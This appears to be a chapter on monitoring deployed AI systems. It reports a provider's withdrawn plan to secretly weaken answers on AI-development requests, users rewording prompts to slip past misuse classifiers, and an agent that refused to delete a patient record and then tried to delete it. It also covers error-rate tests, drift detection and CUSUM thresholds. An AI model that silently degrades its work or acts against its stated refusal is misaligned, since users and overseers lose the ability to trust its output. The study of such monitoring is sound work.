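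Another safeguard would "not be visible to the user", according to the system card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). When a request concerned the development of leading language models, such as the design of chips or training infrastructure, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, or retraining a small part of the model.

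The paragraph was in a 319-page document, but the backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports objections from researchers who usually criticize Anthropic and from safety experts who usually side with it. Anthropic apologized the next day, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and announced that these requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as the others did. It revised the system card on 11 June.

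Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. A visible notice does not answer that objection, because it leaves the restriction in place.

Two very different figures for these safeguards have circulated, and they count different things.

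- **Less than 5 percent of sessions** is the average share of sessions in which the safeguards described in the launch post trigger. A session with one flagged request counts the same as a session with fifty.
- **About 0.03 percent of traffic** was Anthropic's estimate of how much the hidden safeguard would affect, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

Counting sessions instead of requests can by itself make a large difference to the reported rate. If a typical session has 40 requests, and one session in 20 contains a single flagged request, 5 percent of sessions are affected but only 0.125 percent of requests. Both published figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot recompute them without its traffic data. Neither figure measures how many of the flags were mistakes.

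An average fallback rate also hides which users are affected, as Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* points out. If 4 percent of users are biologists, and all of their sessions fall back but no one else's do, the average is 4 percent even though the rate for biologists is 100 percent. Something close to this happened at launch, when Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries so that it could release the model for other work sooner.

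In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. Questions about lab results or symptoms should now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, to the newer Opus 5, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

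The 85 percent figure measures how often the classifier triggers, and a classifier that triggers less often may also miss more. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't include a rate of missed cases. The direction of the change is still plausible, because a classifier that blocks nearly a whole subject blocks many harmless requests that it could allow.

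Anthropic has kept using the method in later models. Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 for dual-use biology and some work on leading language models, and to Opus 4.8 for risky cybersecurity requests.

### Misuse and unreliability are different triggers

These classifiers estimate whether a request could help someone do harm, not whether the main model is working properly. Fable 5 passes a difficult virology question to a less capable model because its own answer might be good enough to help someone do harm. A reliability monitor would not trigger this fallback, since the model is not malfunctioning.

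Nearly every switch described above would count as a false trip, because the main model was working acceptably. For a misuse classifier, the relevant error is instead a *false positive*, a flag on a harmless request.

A reliability monitor could use much of the same machinery to route requests to another model, keep the conversation there, and record which model answered. Bricken and colleagues describe a problem in products with several AI agents, where only the agent that received the refusal moves to the weaker model and the others carry on as before. Developers would face the same problem with a reliability monitor. If the switch is due to a fault in the main model, the other agents should move too.

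Both kinds of monitor also disrupt requests from people who did nothing wrong, and either the provider or the customer has to pay for those requests. In June Anthropic did not charge for the input to a Fable 5 request that it blocked before any answer appeared. By September it did charge for such blocks on Opus 5 and 5.5 in biology, distillation and language-model development. The charges were meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and Anthropic said that false positives were rarest in those categories. Charging customers would be harder to defend if the disruption happened because the provider's own model had become unreliable.

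The choice of a weaker model carries over least well from misuse to unreliability. Its weakness is the reason to use it against misuse, but is a drawback when the problem is unreliability. The switch then helps only if the fallback model avoids whatever is wrong with the main one. Suppose the refund agent has been reading the old returns policy. A weaker model that reads the same document will approve the same late refunds. If the trouble is an unfamiliar kind of request, the weaker model will probably handle it worse.

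A fallback is more useful when the fault is in the main model. For example, a bad update might make the agent get 10 percent of refunds wrong, while last year's model gets 4 percent wrong and an employee who catches every mistake costs $4 per case.

| Refund | Main model's average loss | Older model's average loss | Employee's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5 | $2 | $4 |
| $200 | $20 | $8 | $4 |

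The older model is the cheapest choice for a $50 refund, and the employee is the cheapest for a $200 one. Under the earlier rule for blocking a decision, the shop should also lower the payment limit when it switches models, from $400 for a healthy main model that errs on 1 percent of refunds to $100 for the older one. A weaker model with the same permissions makes more mistakes, and it is not in a restricted state in the formal sense because it is still allowed to do everything the main model was.

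The signals for misuse and unreliability also differ. A misuse classifier can often classify a request before the model responds, while detecting unreliability may require looking at the answer itself or at a pattern across hundreds of answers.

### The argument over silent degradation

In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said it hid its safeguard so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target.

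Someone who sees every flag can keep rewording a request until a version gets through, and the provider then has to widen the classifier to catch the new versions. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. The change may therefore have given a few harmless users worse service.

But secrecy works best against people with few resources. A rival laboratory can run Fable 5's code and measure how fast it trains a model, or give the same problem to several models and compare the results. A student with one question about training infrastructure lacks the means to do this, and may spend a week looking for her own mistake in code that Anthropic deliberately made worse.

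She also cannot report the error. Visible fallbacks produced complaints, and Anthropic asks for such reports so it can narrow its classifiers. If the safeguard were hidden, the company would have to find false positives by reviewing its own traffic, and outsiders would struggle to test its claim that there were very few. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred systems that refuse by default because someone will notice a wrong refusal, but a deliberately weakened answer can go unnoticed.

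Secretly weakening some answers makes users doubt the others too. Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers are poor for ordinary reasons, and the provider secretly weakens another 0.03 percent. Only about one in 170 poor answers is then deliberate, but users cannot tell which. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* sensibly accepts that Anthropic may apply filters that users are told about, even oversensitive ones, and calls the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

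*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even with the announced switches, independent professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting Fable 5 or a lesser model under its name. (Anthropic had by then suspended Fable 5 for other reasons, which "Who may stop a system and who may restart it" covers.) Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer itself, so testers had to search the logs to work out which model had done each task.

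When the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions, the score depended heavily on how Vals AI treated refusals. With Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18 percent, the second best on Vals AI's list. With each refusal counted as a failure, the score was 55.56 percent, which ranked 94th. Both scores are correct, but the first measures the two models together, while the second measures what a customer gets with fallback switched off.

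On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6 percent where safeguards had diverted work to Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may reflect harder tasks rather than a weaker model. The testers could separate the two groups because they had a log of the switches. If the hidden safeguard had affected any of their tasks, they would have had no log of it and would have published the weakened results as Fable 5's own.

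There is even less reason to hide the fallback when a reliability problem triggers it, because a fault in the model can't adapt to the notices. A person who knows that a weaker model is answering can check its work more carefully, just as an A320 pilot can fly more carefully after losing a protection. But people stop reading notices that appear constantly. The refund agent's customer probably doesn't need to know which model approved her $20, but the employee who checks the agent's drafts does, so the model's name should appear on each draft rather than in a log.

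## Signals that a system has become less reliable

The first sign that a system has become unreliable may be an odd input, a strange series of actions or a complaint that arrives a month later.

| What the monitor observes | How it computes the signal | How soon the signal arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of life | Each component sends a short message, or *heartbeat*, at fixed intervals; a *timeout* follows if several fail to arrive | Seconds | A running model that gives wrong answers |
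| Inputs | Compares recent inputs with a stored reference sample | After tens or hundreds of inputs | A change in the right answers when the inputs look the same |
| The model's own uncertainty | Reads the model's probabilities, asks it for a percentage, or compares repeated answers | With the answer | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement | Gives the same input to a second model | With the second answer | Mistakes that both models make |
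| Behaviour | Counts failed or repeated steps and unusual uses of tools | During the task | A wrong decision reached in an orderly way |
| Outcomes | Counts errors found in checks, complaints and human overrides | Hours to months | Errors that nobody checks or reports |

Moving machines also have signals about their physical state, such as speed and distance. "Switching to a simpler backup controller" covers these signals. "Setting the threshold for a trip" covers how bad a reading must be to cause a trip.

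A heartbeat can continue after a system has stopped doing its job, because the part of the program that sends it may be separate from the part that does the work. A test request with a known answer checks the work itself. Every ten minutes, the shop could send its refund agent an invented request about shoes returned on day 45. Once the return period drops to 30 days, the right answer is a refusal, so an agent with the old policy document would fail the test within ten minutes. But someone has to update the expected answer, and an employee who forgets to replace the policy document may forget that too.

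A common measure of change in inputs is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If 70 percent of the refund requests in the reference sample were for less than $50, but only 40 percent of the last 100 were, the gap at $50 is 0.30. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied this measure to the scores of four classifiers that judge whether a text is harmful. It detected 86.8 percent of the changes, and with a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 inputs on average. The changes were easy to detect because most of the new texts were harmful and the reference texts were not. On the more varied traffic of a live service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the detector.

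### Harmful and harmless change

A change in the inputs matters only if the model handles the new inputs worse. In December the shop may receive twice as many gift returns, but the agent may decide them as accurately as other returns. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore argues that a monitor should ignore benign shifts and warn only of harmful ones, which raise the model's error by more than a tolerated amount.

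Statisticians more often classify shifts by what has changed. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same, as with the gift returns. In a *concept shift*, the right answers change, as with the shop's new return period. A monitor that checks only inputs would miss the new return period because customers keep sending the same requests. Either type of shift can be harmful or harmless.

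People are also poor judges of which changes will hurt a model. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones and tested whether its error had risen by 10 percentage points. Only moving the digit within the frame was consistently harmful, though to a human eye it is arguably the mildest distortion. When they added fog to photographs, only the thickest of three levels consistently did significant harm.

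In one medical case, a model's inputs and the right answers changed together. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the health-records company Epic Systems to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's daily alerts in four health systems before and after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. Alerts rose by 43 percent, although the number of patients in hospital fell by 35 percent as hospitals cancelled planned operations. That is 2.2 times as many alerts per patient (1.43/0.65).

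The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis-alerting model in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts. COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, and fever had become a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis.

We can't tell from the alert count how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Patients with planned operations had stayed away, so those who remained were sicker on average, and some of them probably did have sepsis. But the count was available the same day, while a firm diagnosis can take much longer. The count showed that nurses and doctors were receiving far more alerts per patient.

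Comparing a system with its past performance also assumes that the past performance was acceptable. A separate study of Michigan patients from before the pandemic, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), found that the same model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. A monitor that used those months as its baseline would have treated that performance as normal.

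### Testing whether the error rate has risen

The most direct approach is to measure the error rate, but checking it repeatedly with an ordinary statistical test makes a false alarm more likely. A test set to give a false alarm 10 percent of the time does so if an engineer checks once, but each additional check is another chance for a false alarm. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated checking after every new case, the ordinary test's false-alarm rate soon exceeded 10 percent.

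The method uses a *time-uniform* bound, which holds at all times simultaneously, so whoever monitors the system can check it as often as they like. The method needs *labels*, meaning correct answers for at least some live cases.

1. Before launch, measure the model's errors on cases with known answers and calculate an upper bound *U* on its true error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance *ε*, the largest rise in the error rate that is acceptable.
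3. After launch, recalculate a lower bound *L* on the live error rate each time a label arrives.
4. Raise an alarm when *L* > *U* + *ε*.

If the live error rate never exceeds the original rate plus *ε*, the probability that the method ever raises an alarm is at most *δ*, the sum of the error probabilities allowed for *U* and *L*. The guarantee holds for any model and almost any kind of shift, provided the loss from each case has a fixed maximum.

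Suppose staff check 1,000 of the refund agent's decisions before launch and find 10 wrong. If we allow each bound a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, *U* is about 2 percent, and a tolerance of 3 percentage points puts the alarm level at 5 percent. After launch, staff find 12 errors in the first 100 decisions they check. With so few cases, *L* is still below 5 percent, so there is no alarm. If the error rate is still 12 percent after 200 decisions, a standard time-uniform bound puts *L* above 5 percent and the alarm sounds.

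This version works best when the error rate is steady after launch. If the rate drifts, *L* becomes a bound on the average error rate since launch, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. If the agent gets 1 percent of its first 10,000 decisions wrong and then starts getting 12 percent wrong, its average error rate doesn't pass 5 percent until about 5,700 decisions later.

As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, which no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm and ensures only that the average time until one is at least 1/*δ* steps. With *δ* at 5 percent, that minimum is 20 steps, so an operator who wants it to be 20,000 steps has to set *δ* at 0.005 percent. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023)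 shows that larger rises in error are detected sooner on average.

#### When labels are late or few

Late labels don't affect the false-alarm guarantee, because the test can process each label whenever it arrives, but they do delay the alarm. If the shop checks 20 decisions a day and each check takes two weeks to settle, 200 results take 24 days to come in: 10 days to start all the checks and 14 for the last one to settle.

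The choice of cases to label can do more damage than the delay in labeling them. Customers will probably complain if the agent refuses a valid claim, but they won't complain if it pays them money they weren't owed. If the shop relies on complaints for its labels, an agent that approves every claim will appear perfect. Staff should check a random sample of claims.

A second model can reduce the number of cases that people have to check. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the second model labels many cases and a few human labels correct its bias. For example, the second model might judge 1,500 of the agent's refunds and mark 6 percent as wrong. Staff then check another 100 and find 8 wrong, while the second model marks only 5 of the same 100 as wrong. It therefore undercounts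 by 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 9 percent. The estimate stays unbiased even if the second model is poor, but a poor model improves precision very little.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered questions, with 1 human label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450. By then, the small model had still answered about 2,700 questions (170 steps of 16 cases) at an unacceptable error rate. The main settings allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

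### WATCH and its successors

Another group of methods treats evidence of change as a gambler's winnings. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build on one of these, the *conformal test martingale*. (A martingale is a sequence of values, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair game, whose expected next value equals the present one.)

The method gives each new case a score for strangeness, such as the gap between the prediction and the right answer. It then computes a *p-value*, the share of cases so far that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that it will not be, and each case multiplies her wealth by

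1 + *b* × (*p* − 0.5),

where *b* is −1 for a bet on low p-values, 1 for a bet on high ones and 0 for no bet. With no change, she cannot expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that her wealth ever reaches *c* times its starting value to 1/*c*. If an alarm sounds at 100 times the starting value, the chance of ever having a false one is at most 1 percent. Suppose that after a change the p-values are all around 0.1 and she is betting on low ones. Each case then multiplies her wealth by 1.4, and she passes 100 after 14 cases.

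The standard version also reacts to harmless changes. WATCH corrects for this by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the present inputs. If refund requests for gifts have become three times as common, each past request of that kind gets three times its former weight relative to other cases. WATCH estimates the weights with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. It also runs a separate test on the inputs alone, which triggers the weighting and helps diagnose the cause of an alarm.

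| Test on inputs alone | Weighted test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | The inputs changed, and the weighting compensated |
| Detects a change | Alarm | The inputs changed too much for the weighting to compensate |
| Detects nothing | Alarm | The right answers changed |

The diagnosis in the last row is the weakest, because the test on inputs may simply have missed a change.

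In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues used US survey data on medical spending and shifted the inputs after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The shift was harmless because the model's predicted ranges still contained the right answer at least 90 percent of the time. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard test raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not. With photographs, the standard test raised an alarm when fewer than half of the images had slightly altered brightness, while WATCH raised none until 70 percent of them had the strongest alteration.

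They also compared how well WATCH and the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas detect concept shifts, limiting the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent. The figures are the average number of cases between the change and the alarm.

| Data | WATCH | Test of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconducting materials | 173 | 803 |

WATCH was three to almost five times as fast, but the comparison depends on the type of guarantee. When both methods restarted repeatedly and controlled only the average time to a false alarm, they were about equally fast on the first two data sets (102 against 111 cases, and 156 against 154). The methods also test for different changes. WATCH can react to a change in the pattern of errors that leaves the average error unchanged, which an operator who cares only about the average would count as a false trip.

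WATCH also needs labels, because its score compares a prediction with the right answer, so late labels delay it. Its experiments used tabular data and small images, and did not test language models. The first four versions of the paper also left out a condition of the main theorem, that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations and added the condition. They report that their experiments are unaffected, because the shifts they test for satisfy it.

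The standard method for detecting distribution shift adds each new case to the sample it uses for comparison. After a shift, the sample fills up with shifted cases, so later ones no longer look unusual. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes this weakness, and Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, avoid it by keeping that sample fixed.

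Liu and colleagues also address a second difficulty. A gambler who keeps betting while nothing changes slowly loses her money and has to win it back after a shift. In their experiments, an earlier method took about nine times as long to detect a shift that came after 4,000 normal cases. Their method splits the starting money among many gamblers who begin betting at different times and hold their share until then, so the one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. It detected shifts after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases two to five times as fast as the earlier methods. It needs no labels, so it gives early warning when labels are late, but it cannot tell whether the change is harmful.

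### Does a language model's confidence track its correctness?

A model's own uncertainty arrives with its answer, long before any label. The simplest way to get it is to ask the model for a percentage. Another is to repeat the question and see how much the answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning and calculate

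*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If the refund agent approves a request in all ten of ten attempts, *H* is 0. If it approves five times and refuses five times, *H* is 1. This catches answers that are close to a coin toss but misses mistakes the model makes every time. An agent that reads the old returns policy would approve the late refund ten times out of ten.

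A confidence figure is *calibrated* if answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. The National Academies committee considers calibrated uncertainty a requirement for any learned component in a safety-critical system. Language models were far from calibrated in 2025. On *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), a set of very hard academic questions, the leading models had calibration errors above 70 percent. That figure exaggerates the problem because the exam includes only questions that leading models had got wrong, which favours questions on which models are confidently mistaken.

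Access to tools can worsen a model's calibration. OpenAI's *BrowseComp* (2025) tests models on questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Browsing raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.6 to 1.9 percent, but it also raised the model's calibration error from 69 to 82 percent. Finding a plausible answer may raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy.

The most direct evidence for agents on long tasks comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), which collected agents' estimates of their own success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded 22 percent of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than a review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Estimates were best calibrated when the agent was told to look for bugs in the work.

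Long tasks also require very precise confidence estimates. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and one failure ruins the task, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. A monitor that used the confidence at each step to predict which tasks will fail would have to distinguish 99 percent from 99.9 percent, and nothing in these results suggests that it could. Real agents can sometimes correct a bad step, so they would fail less often than these figures imply.

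An overconfident model's confidence can still be useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *BrowseComp*, OpenAI had its research agent attempt each question many times and kept the most confident answer, which improved results by 15 to 25 percent over a single attempt. An operator can also correct the stated confidence. If past answers with a stated confidence of 90 percent were right 60 percent of the time, the monitor can treat 90 percent as 60 percent. The committee notes that this correction takes little data, but that the data must closely resemble the inputs the system receives in use. The correction is therefore least dependable after those inputs shift, when the operator most needs it.

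Training can also help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". An accompanying OpenAI article compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. They had similar accuracy, 22 and 24 percent, but one declined to answer half of the questions and got 26 percent wrong, while the other almost never declined and got 75 percent wrong. Stronger models have since replaced all the models in these tests, but greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration, so an operator has to measure calibration again for each new model, on her own tasks.

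### Disagreement and behaviour

A second model can reveal errors that the first makes with confidence, if it doesn't make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The problem is worse for the refund agent because it can only approve or refuse, so two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

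Disagreement between models is more informative about unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies committee separates uncertainty due to too little training data from uncertainty due to noise or missing information. Models trained separately on similar data tend to disagree where the data were thin, so engineers use groups of them to estimate the first kind. These groups are less useful for the second kind because all of the models can lack the same information, as when a customer's photograph doesn't show the damaged side of a parcel.

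An agent that works in many steps also leaves a trail of actions that a monitor can check. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG* (2026) lists failures to look for, including a tool call with the wrong details, a required step skipped or done out of order, a risky action taken without confirmation, and work that wastes time or money. It examines the whole run because the final answer may look harmless even if an earlier step was harmful.

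A few lines of code can detect some of these signals. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, flag any agent that makes the same tool call three times in a row. In one run, an agent correctly calculated a company's average profit, then repeated the calculation until it reached the limit of ten turns. They also compare what an agent writes with what it does, which can catch failures that a monitor reading only the text would miss. One agent refused a request to delete a patient's record "just for fun", then read the file several times and tried to run code that would remove the record.

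Yu and colleagues report that a supervisor built on such rules would have stopped the violations they observed without stopping legitimate work. However, they tested it on the runs that had suggested the rules, which covered only four tasks and used models that are now old. Repetition can also be legitimate, as when an agent checks every minute whether a payment has cleared.

### Anthropic's three faults, August 2025

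Complaints are slow and messy, but they are sometimes the first sign of a fault. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) describes three separate faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models.

| Fault | Began | Main fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
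| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| A change to the way the system picks each next word exposed a compiler bug | 25 August | 4 September, later for some models | The system sometimes left out the most probable word |

The first fault lasted a month. It initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4, and the level of user complaints looked normal. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers misrouted more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change. It had opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the fault began.

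The company's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the final result may show no difference. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports looked contradictory.

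A fault of this size barely changes an average score. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of test questions correctly on a healthy server and 60 percent on a faulty one. If 0.8 percent of requests reach faulty servers, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points, and it would take about 240,000 questions to distinguish that drop from chance. A few dozen questions would be enough if they all went to faulty servers. Operators should therefore test each type of server separately. Anthropic said it would run quality checks continuously on its live systems and make its evaluations more sensitive.

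The average also understated how noticeable the fault was to some users. A conversation that reached the wrong kind of server tended to stay there, so a few people got repeated bad answers while most got none. A rise in complaints from a small group can be a better signal than a flat average, and a monitor can look for it by counting complaints per user and per server.

### When the signal is missing

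A monitor also needs a rule for missing or outdated readings, and the cautious rule is to treat them as bad readings. To apply it, the monitor has to track how old each reading is, and the software has to record a missing reading as something other than a number. Cloudflare's older software didn't meet the second requirement when it gave every visitor a score of zero.

Leong found the same mistake in monitors built on language models that reason before they answer. If the operator sets the output limit too low, the model uses all of it on reasoning and returns an empty reply, which the software then converts into a default score. With a limit of 16 *tokens*, the word fragments in which models write, none of three such models returned a valid score for any of 100 texts. OpenAI's o3 needed 46 tokens to score half of the ordinary texts and 117 to score half of a set of longer, harmful ones,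 so a limit between the two would have lost more scores on the harmful texts, which mattered most. Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a failure.

The rule's main drawback is false trips. Suppose a data feed at the shop breaks for harmless reasons on 30 days a year, and each day in the restricted state costs $200 in staff time. The rule then costs $6,000 a year. An agent that approved everything could lose $30,000 in three hours, so the rule is worth having if it prevents at least one such loss every five years. The rule also lets anyone who can cut the feed restrict the agent, whether an attacker or a careless technician.

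Each signal needs its own age limit. A heartbeat may be out of date after 15 seconds, but the results of staff checks are already two weeks old when they arrive. A one-day limit on those results would keep the agent in the restricted state permanently. A 15-day limit avoids this and still exposes a broken reporting system about a day after the last result arrives. But these results only show how well the agent was working two weeks earlier, so the shop also needs a faster signal to catch new faults.

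One benefit of the false trips is that they expose a broken monitor. If an operator gave Leong's o3 monitor a limit of 46 tokens and blocked every text without a score, half of her ordinary traffic would stop, and she would find and raise the limit on the first day. If she instead gave those texts a default score, the traffic would continue and she might never learn that half of it had gone unchecked.

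## Setting the threshold for a trip

A reading causes a trip only if it crosses a *threshold*, which the designer has to choose. Suppose the shop's monitor records the share of refund requests that the agent approves each hour. In healthy hours the share averages 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A certain fault raises the average to 86 percent, with the same spread. The share will be higher in some healthy hours than in some faulty ones, so every threshold allows some errors. Lowering the threshold reduces missed faults but causes more false trips.

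The table covers 10,000 hourly checks, or about 14 months, and the fault is present during 10 of them. A false trip costs the shop $50 in staff time. The agent handles 200 requests an hour, averaging $50 each. Each faulty hour that the monitor misses adds 32 wrong refunds, which cost $1,600.

| Trip when approvals exceed | False trips | Faulty hours missed, out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
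| 78 percent | 227 | 0.2 | $11,700 |
| 80 percent | 62 | 0.7 | $4,200 |
| 82 percent | 13 | 1.6 | $3,200 |
| 84 percent | 2 | 3.1 | $5,100 |

The cheapest of these thresholds is 82 percent, even though it misses about one faulty hour in six. If the fault were present for 100 hours instead of 10, the cheapest would be 80 percent. The calculation extends the *B*/*W* rule from one decision to many, and it also requires knowing how often the fault occurs. A shop that has never seen the fault has to guess this frequency and correct it later.

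### When real trouble is rare

A monitor that detects 95 percent of faulty hours and gives a false alarm in only 1 percent of healthy ones sounds accurate. Over the same 10,000 hours, it produces these trips:

- 10 faulty hours × 0.95 = 9.5 true trips
- 9,990 healthy hours × 0.01 = 99.9 false trips

Fewer than 9 percent of the trips are real. The cause is the *base rate*, the share of all checks that take place during real trouble. If *π* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

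share of trips that are real = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

When *π* is small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Catching every faulty hour would raise the share of trips that are real only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 49 percent.

Counting by the hour even makes the monitor look more reliable than it is. If the 10 faulty hours belong to a single fault and the agent stays restricted after the first trip, the staff deal with about 100 false trips for every real one. An employee who has investigated 20 trips and found nothing has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may stop investigating.

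One remedy is to trip only after two alarms in a row. If false alarms in successive hours are independent, the chance of two together is 0.01 × 0.01, which gives about one false trip in 10,000 hours. The monitor still almost certainly catches a ten-hour fault, and the average delay grows by only about an hour. But false alarms often have lasting causes. A January sale might raise the approval rate all day, and the second alarm would then add very little evidence of a fault.

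### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Waiting for two consecutive alarms uses only the last two readings and treats a reading just above the threshold the same as one far above it. The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) test, which the statistician E. S. Page developed in the 1950s, instead keeps a running total of the evidence. In the refund agent example, staff check whether each output was right, and the shop wants to detect a rise in the agent's error rate from 2 to 6 percent.

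1. For each checked output, compare how probable the result is at the two error rates and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. An error is three times as likely at 6 percent as at 2 percent, so it scores ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10. A correct output scores ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.042.
2. Add the score to the running sum.
3. If the sum is below zero, set it to zero.
4. Trip when the sum reaches the threshold *h*.

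A short run of outputs might go like this.

| Outputs checked | Change | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| One correct | −0.04 | 0 (reset) |
| One wrong | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| Ten correct | −0.42 | 0.68 |
| One wrong | +1.10 | 1.78 |

The effect of a single error wears off after 27 correct outputs. At an error rate of 2 percent, errors usually come further apart than that, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 6 percent they come about every 17 outputs, and the sum climbs. The reset also prevents a long good record from hiding a recent failure, as it could in the error-rate test in "Signals that a system has become less reliable".

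The threshold, *h*, determines how often the test gives a false alarm. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average number of outputs before a false alarm is at least *e*^*h*. If the shop will accept at most about one false alarm in 10,000 outputs, it can set *h* = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21.

To estimate the delay, we need the average score per output once the error rate has risen to 6 percent:

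0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267.

This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions. The sum has to climb 9.21 in steps that average 0.0267, which takes about 345 outputs. In that time the agent makes about 21 errors, compared with the 7 it would make at its normal rate.

The figure of 345 is a first-order approximation that ignores the resets and the amount by which the last error carries the sum past the threshold. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) shows that the relative error of such an estimate shrinks as the threshold rises. By an upper bound in the 2019 paper, the refund agent's average delay is at most about 446 outputs.

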